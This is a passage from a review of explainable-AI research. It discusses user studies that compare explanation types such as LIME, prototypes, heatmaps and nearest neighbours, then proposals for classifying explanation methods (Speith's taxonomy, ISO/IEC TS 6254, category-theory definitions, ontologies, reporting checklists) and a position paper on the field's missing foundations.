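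Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant: LIME on tabular data and prototypes in counterfactual simulation. About one in twenty would reach that level by chance even if no explanation helped. The results are also too imprecise to rank the types. On tabular data, LIME's improvement was about 10 points greater than that of prototypes, but the margin of error for that difference is roughly 13 points.

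Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. The combination received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help students predict more accurately.

Individual cases suggest how the type of explanation might matter. In one case, the anchor for a positive classification was the word "bittersweet", and the students had to predict the output after "teary" replaced it. The anchor was no guide once the word was gone. Necessary conditions would be more helpful for such questions. But the decision boundary method, which looks for a change that reverses the output, had the smallest gain on this task.

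### Nearest neighbours against heatmaps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared examples with heatmaps. They asked 320 people without special training to decide whether an image network's label was correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw one of three heatmaps or the three nearest training photographs from the predicted class. One heatmap method, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's answer. Another heatmap came from a program that highlights the main object without using any information about the network being explained.

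Each group had at least 30 people, and each person judged 30 photographs. Some photographs had been slightly altered to fool the network. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between people in brackets.

| What people saw besides the label | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% (8.3) | 61.7% (11.4) |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% (8.1) | 60.6% (9.3) |
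| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% (6.9) | 56.7% (10.6) |
| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 72.1% (7.6) | 61.7% (10.9) |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% (5.9) | 57.2% (10.6) |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the unrelated heatmap. Their lead over the Grad-CAM group was 3.5 points, or about half a standard deviation, with a margin of error almost as large. On dog breeds, people with nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence. The neighbours often showed a breed so similar to the right one that non-experts couldn't tell them apart.

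The ranking also depended on the mix of photographs, so the same people's answers can support opposite conclusions about examples. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the dog results without the altered photographs and weighted easy and hard cases by how often they usually occur. Nearest neighbours then came first at 82.9%, ahead of the network's confidence threshold at 81.1%.

Eleven machine learning researchers did a similar task on ImageNet. The six given nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five given Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The difference is in the same direction, but the groups are too small to establish its size.

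Common automatic scores for heatmaps predicted these results poorly. They measure how well a heatmap overlaps with the object in the photograph, and their correlation with people's accuracy was never above 0.22.

### What differs besides the type

The explanations in these comparisons always differ in more than type. Nguyen and colleagues tried heatmaps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them as too noisy to be useful, so Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation don't represent heatmaps in general. Everyone in the main study also saw three random training photographs of the predicted class before each question. The ImageNet comparison was therefore between nearest neighbours and heatmaps, both after random examples, and people who had seen no examples might have gained more from the neighbours.

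The prototypes in Hase and Bansal's study were whole film reviews or census records. They came with feature scores, which the program calculated by removing features, so the students received two types of explanation at once. The prototype method also needed its own network, whereas LIME and Anchors explained an ordinary one.

*HIVE* (2021) is a framework for comparing visual explanations through a common task. It covers Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet and BagNet. BagNet is a built-in method that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. A common task removes one source of differences, but the explanations still came from different networks. For the bird photographs, the Grad-CAM heatmaps explained the decisions of a standard network trained for the purpose, while ProtoPNet's explanations were of its own decisions.

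How an explanation is displayed can also change what people learn from it. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* sorted the prototypes by class and hid their similarity values, although the network uses these values to classify. It also objects to asking people for detailed ratings of vague concepts. A poor result for prototypes might therefore be due to how they were shown or what people were asked.

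An explanation's length may matter more than its type. Covert and colleagues cite research in which people found SHAP displays harder to understand than simpler explanations. They also cite research in which longer explanations took more effort and sometimes led to worse conclusions. ProtoPNet's explanations are among the most complex that *HIVE* covers, while an anchor may contain a single word, so a study that compares the two also compares a long explanation with a short one.

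These influences are hard to separate even with many user studies. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 274 papers on healthcare applications, but only 82 met their criteria. Of the rest, 84 had no user study, 39 didn't evaluate the explanation itself, and 18 had participants who lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training judging predictions about breast cancer.

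Most studies in the field measure understanding, trust or performance, but Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues find no agreement on how to define or measure what makes an explanation good. This makes it hard to combine one hospital's results for heatmaps with another's results for examples. A direct comparison would need to apply several methods of each type to the same model and show their explanations in more than one way. Even some built-in methods could be compared this way, since Grad-CAM could explain the same ProtoPNet that supplies the prototypes.

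## Proposals for a consistent classification

Many disputes about labels arise because classification schemes give each method only one place. An obvious remedy is to allow several labels per method and state what each one describes. Speith proposes such a taxonomy, along with a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them.

### An entry with several dimensions

The taxonomy takes the independent scales of the conceptual approach and adds one scale for how a method works and another for its result. A method can have more than one value on a scale. The table shows a possible entry for LIME. Speith states only the two results, and the other values follow from LIME's design and from labels reviewers have given it.

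| Dimension | LIME |
|---|---|
| Stage | Post-hoc |
| Applicability | Model-agnostic |
| Scope | Local |
| Functioning | Perturbations |
| Result | Surrogate model; feature relevance |
| Output format | Mixed |
| Problem type | Classification |
| Input data | Text, images, tables |

Most of the conflict over LIME disappears, because "perturbation-based" has a dimension of its own and "surrogate" and "feature importance" can both be results.

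Some overlap remains. The output format "mixed" is unnecessary if a method can have several formats. Speith also adds the format "model" for surrogates that are not turned into scores or pictures, but this format repeats part of the result dimension.

Allowing several values per method can also avoid a dispute without resolving it. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both use a network's structure and compare the input with a reference. If both methods get both labels, reviewers no longer have to choose between the labels, but the functioning dimension no longer distinguishes the methods.

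The taxonomy also has no field for what counts as a feature, although this choice can change the explanation. When LIME masks the approved applicant's three features separately and weights all the copies equally, high income, no past default and long employment score 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4. If the lender instead treats income and employment as one feature, "secure finances", and masks them together, there are only four copies. The model approves only the copy with nothing masked, so "no past default" and "secure finances" score 1/2 each. "No past default" scores three times as high as income in the first explanation but the same as "secure finances" in the second, and the taxonomy's entry for LIME is the same in both cases.

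Speith comes close to this problem when suggesting subcategories of feature relevance. Counterfactuals concern the model's own inputs, whereas TCAV concerns user-defined concepts, so they could be placed in different subcategories by type of feature. However, that distinction would not separate two ways of grouping the same inputs.

Another proposal is to add a scale for fidelity, meaning how well an explanation represents what happens in the model. Speith expects model-specific methods to do better on it because they use the model's internals. But guided backpropagation also uses these internals, and its heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Because the results of such tests also depend on the task, a single fidelity value per method would be hard to defend.

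### Fact sheets and question trees

Speith wants a database of classified methods, because a taxonomy is of little practical use until somebody classifies methods with it. Users could search and sort the database by the dimensions that interest them. For example, a psychologist might start with the result and output format, then look up methods that display feature relevance as a picture.

Sokol and Flach proposed fact sheets that describe a method by more than thirty attributes. Some attributes allow intermediate values. For example, a method can be specific to a class of models, rather than model-agnostic or specific to one model. This value suits Grad-CAM, which works with many convolutional networks. A searchable database would answer much of Speith's objection that readers lose the overview, since users could display five fields and hide the rest. However, someone would still have to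 fill in all the attributes, and reviewers could disagree about any of them.

The decision tree is for people who know what they need but not which method provides it. It could begin with whether the AI system already exists or still has to be designed, and high-stakes fields could have trees of their own. The idea comes from Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, who built a question tree for AI Explainability 360, IBM's open-source collection of explanation methods. Its users make up to five choices:

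1. A single fixed explanation, or one they can explore interactively
2. An explanation of the data or of the model
3. One prediction or the whole model
4. A model that explains itself, or a post-hoc method
5. For a post-hoc explanation of one prediction, features or similar cases; for one of the whole model, a surrogate or a visualisation

The tree places LIME at the end of the path "static, model, local, post-hoc, features", together with SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactuals. It lists surrogates only among the global methods, so it classifies LIME by its scores and leaves out the surrogate that produces them. This is reasonable for someone who will see only the scores, but it again gives each method only one label.

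Arya and colleagues illustrate the tree with a bank where three people need different explanations of the same model. A loan officer who wants to check an approval follows the local branch to similar cases. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change follows the same branch to features. An executive who wants an overview takes the global branch to a surrogate model.

According to Speith, the 2019 tree was meant not to repeat any question, whereas Speith's own tree would allow repeats. But the published paths of the 2019 tree do repeat one, because the choice of a post-hoc method comes up under both "local" and "global".

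The software doesn't follow the tree exactly. Arya and colleagues organised the code by the stages of building a model, which suits data scientists, and also separated methods that need a model's internals from those that don't. As a result, some methods have two labels within the same project. For example, ProtoDash, which selects representative cases, is a local post-hoc method when the loan officer uses the tree but a data explainer in the code.

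### An international specification

The broadest attempt at agreement is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025). The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this technical specification, TS 6254, in September 2025. Its introduction complains of inconsistent terminology and offers a "non-exhaustive taxonomy" to help people comply with regulations. The contents list divides the properties of explanation methods into four groups:

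- Needs: the audience's expertise, the activity in which the explanation plays a part, its scope, completeness and depth, the reasoning path, and whether the explanation is implicit or explicit.
- Forms: numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based, and interactive tools.
- Technical approaches: empirical analysis, post-hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, and designs in which the architecture or task helps to explain the output.
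- Technical constraints: how generally the method applies, how much access to the model it requires, and what it requires of the display.

This proposal puts more emphasis on the audience's needs than most older schemes do. However, its forms of explanation seem to repeat an old problem, which is that the categories overlap. For instance, a past customer's file printed as text would be both "example-based" and "textual".

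ISO/IEC charges 204 Swiss francs for the full text, and the free preview ends shortly after the definitions begin. The preview does not show how the specification defines the properties, whether a method can have several values, or where LIME, counterfactuals and feature removal belong. An annex of about ten pages illustrates the properties of particular methods and might cover some of this. The preview also does not show whether any regulator or company has classified methods this way.

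A draft that ISO/IEC dated March 2025 contains more of the definitions, though the final wording may differ. The draft separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box gives a program access only to its outputs, and an opaque box isn't intelligible in itself. The lender's rule would be a closed box if applicants could see only its decisions, but it wouldn't be opaque. A large network with public weights is opaque but not closed.

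The draft also distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, from a justification, which is enough to reach the decision but may not have affected it. "High income and no past default" would justify the applicant's approval even if the lender's program had checked employment and not income. Few of the older taxonomies have a field for this distinction. In a note on features, the draft says that a model's inputs may differ from what a user entered, because the system may process the data first.

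### Mathematical definitions

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, try to replace informal definitions with mathematical ones. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that can describe processes by what goes in, what comes out and how the processes connect. If X stands for a model's inputs, Y for its outputs and P for its parameters, they define three kinds of explainer by what each receives:

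- Post-hoc: Y × X × P, from a trained model
- Model-agnostic: Y × X
- Model-specific: Y × X × P

These definitions make "access to the model" precise, but they are hard to apply to surrogate methods such as LIME, which Barbiero and colleagues list as both post-hoc and model-agnostic. LIME would have to receive the model's parameters as a post-hoc method but not as a model-agnostic one. The definitions are compatible only if LIME can receive the parameters and ignore them.

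Barbiero and colleagues also separate syntactic explanations, which are sentences in a formal language, from semantic ones, which give those sentences a concrete interpretation. For the loan applicant, the syntactic version of LIME's explanation would be that A, B and C are relevant. The semantic version is the bar chart, in which each bar's length shows how relevant a feature is. Grad-CAM's heatmaps have the same structure, with pixels in place of columns. They conclude that anyone can convert a heatmap into a list of feature scores and back if both have the same number of features. This supports treating the two as one type of attribution, but the condition again depends on what counts as a feature. Barbiero and colleagues apply the theory only to examples they chose themselves.

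### Questions, evidence and assumptions

In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary of things and the relations between them. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) uses the Explanation Ontology, an earlier project with the same lead author. The ontology represents fifteen types of explanation, such as contrastive and case-based, and links each type to methods that can supply it. This adds the questions that LIME's scores are supposed to answer, which are missing from LIME's entry in Speith's taxonomy.

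In the MetaExplainer program, a language model assigns a question about diabetes risk to one of five explanation types. The program looks up a suitable method in the ontology, runs it and has a language model put the result into words. For contrastive explanations, it uses SHAP. This works only if the question is matched to the right method, and SHAP scores don't always show what would happen if a feature changed.

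Chari and colleagues tested the program with 20 students and researchers. More than 90% said it helped them trust the AI, but its written explanations scored only 25% on an automatic measure of faithfulness to the material supplied. The test shows that a program can use the ontology, but not that people outside the original group have adopted it.

Zhong's framework, GFGE, from October 2026, instead describes the steps that lead to an explanation. Each step has one of five roles. For LIME they are:

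- Data interpretation: convert the features into a form people can read.
- Model interpretation: none, because LIME doesn't use the internals.
- Output interpretation: record the prediction and the outputs for the altered copies.
- Post-hoc analysis: make the copies and fit the surrogate.
- Aggregation: turn the coefficients into an explanation for the intended reader.

Every claim also has an evidence record that lists its source, the step that produced it, the earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. If LIME scores features that mean nothing to the applicant, the problem falls under data interpretation, even though the calculation may be correct. Explanations that look identical can also have different roles. A rule from the lender's own model belongs under model interpretation, while the same rule from a surrogate model belongs under post-hoc analysis.

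Zhong compared GFGE with two other schemes on three methods. One person did all the coding, and there was no user study. The comparison is evidence that GFGE can describe these methods, but it did not measure whether different people would assign the same roles.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, classify methods by philosophical assumptions. They ask whether the inventors of a method treated explanations as something that exists independently of people, and how they thought people could come to know them. This gives four groups:

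| Group | Assumption about explanations | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | They exist, and people can know them fully | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Contemporary realist | They exist, but people know them only from a particular viewpoint | LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM |
| Interpretivist | They exist only in people's minds | Layer-wise relevance propagation, ProtoPNet |
| Postmodernist | They exist only as comparisons | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |

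This is the only scheme here that records how a method's inventors justified it. But it puts methods that can produce the same scores in different groups. The version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise converges to the same scores as SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values for the loan applicant. It's hard to see why a hospital should accept a set of scores from one method and reject the same scores from another because the methods' inventors justified them differently.

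Mattioli and colleagues assigned all the methods to categories themselves. They concede that later work may justify a method in a new way, that the boundaries between categories aren't always clear, and that the analysis may be more than everyday development requires. Their classification seems more useful for comparing the arguments in papers than for choosing a method.

### A checklist for reporting scores

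Sarpong and Commey don't try to find the right label for a method. They propose that researchers report ten things whenever they publish feature scores. Here is how the checklist could look for the equal-weight LIME scores of 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4:

| Item | Report for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The lender's rule; 1 for approval and 0 for refusal |
| Features and display | Income, past default and employment separately; signed scores |
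| Reference | 0 for each masked feature |
| Value function or perturbation distribution | All eight masked copies, equally weighted |
| Path or sampling | No sampling, since the fit uses every copy |
| Mathematical properties | A feature the model ignores scores 0; the scores add up to 5/4, not 1 |
| Approximation and randomness | None in the calculation |
| Sanity check | The scores change to 1, 0, 0 if the rule becomes "approve = A" |
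| Faithfulness and stability | The surrogate accounts for 73% of the variation; yes-or-no features leave no small changes for a stability test |
| Known failure modes | The surrogate predicts 1/2 for an applicant whose only qualification is no past default, but the lender would refuse |

The sanity check and the 73% are only rough equivalents of the tests Sarpong and Commey recommend, which they designed for trained models. Even so, the report includes information missing from LIME's entry in the taxonomy. Treating income and employment as one feature would change the second item, and giving more weight to copies near the original would change the fourth.

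The checklist requires researchers to say what they used as a feature, which is enough to prevent some false comparisons, although it doesn't settle what a feature should be. In the photograph comparison by Krishna and colleagues, for example, the methods scored features of different sizes. Sarpong and Commey say that such scores aren't directly comparable unless researchers state how they grouped the features.

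The checklist applies only to methods that divide one prediction among features, so it doesn't cover explanations that consist of a nearest neighbour, a rule or a counterfactual. The paper illustrates it with two short reports by its authors, one on a credit-risk model and one on an image classifier, and describes it as a proposal, not a standard the research community has ratified.

### One taxonomy or several

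Speith doesn't expect the combined taxonomy to suit everyone. Specialists in pathology or recommender systems may need categories that would be useless elsewhere, and scholars outside computer science may not care about technical dimensions. A psychologist might prefer to sort methods by the type of explanation they produce, and could start with Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, which Speith cites. Miller found that explanations should be contrastive, select what matters for the purpose, avoid probabilities and take the listener's background into account. Those criteria would place a counterfactual far from a list of SHAP scores, although Speith's taxonomy puts both under feature relevance.

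The IBM toolkit supports this view, since its developers needed one arrangement for people choosing an explanation and another for people writing code. However, newcomers then have to work out when two labels mean the same thing. A shared database could reduce this problem if each taxonomy were a different way of sorting the same entries.

A database of explanation methods would only work if different people filled in the entries the same way. Zhong suggests a test that could be adapted for any of these schemes. Researchers would fix the rules in advance, choose unfamiliar methods by a stated procedure, have at least two people classify them independently, and report how often they agree. Without such a test, the old disagreements could recur in every field of a thirty-field database.

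### Foundations before new methods

Better labels may not help much if researchers haven't decided what explanations are for. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has developed methods before establishing goals and ways to test them. Cynthia Rudin, who advocates built-in explanations, is a co-author. The paper calls for research to prioritize definitions, required properties, evaluation and practical use, though it doesn't call for a halt to new methods.

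One study used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined an objective for explanations and only 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

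Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who named 40 different methods. Eight of the 34 said they hadn't known which method to choose, nine how to set its parameters, and 15 how to check an explanation's quality. A decision tree could help the first group, but a taxonomy alone would do little for the others. Still, 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful, though Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

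The position paper gives LIME as an example of an unclear definition, because users have to choose how large a neighbourhood the surrogate should imitate, but nobody has specified what this choice means for the explanation. This criticism is partly out of date. The 2022 framework by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, two of whom also co-wrote the position paper, defines the neighbourhood mathematically as the set of inputs on which the surrogate should match the model. It is still unclear which neighbourhood fits a particular user's question.

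Moshkovitz and colleagues consider counterfactuals better defined, because the goal is to find the smallest change that alters the output. But someone still has to choose how to measure the size of a change, and Wachter and colleagues showed with their law-school example how much that choice can matter.

One proposed checklist for papers about explainability has five points: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with users in a realistic setting. The last two would exclude much current work, or at least require authors to be more modest about its usefulness.

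One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their predictions improve on shared benchmarks, while explainability researchers have no comparable measure of progress. The deletion tests by Covert and colleagues support this reply, because how the explanations ranked depended on how the test removed pixels. A new method can therefore look better than existing ones on one test and worse on another.
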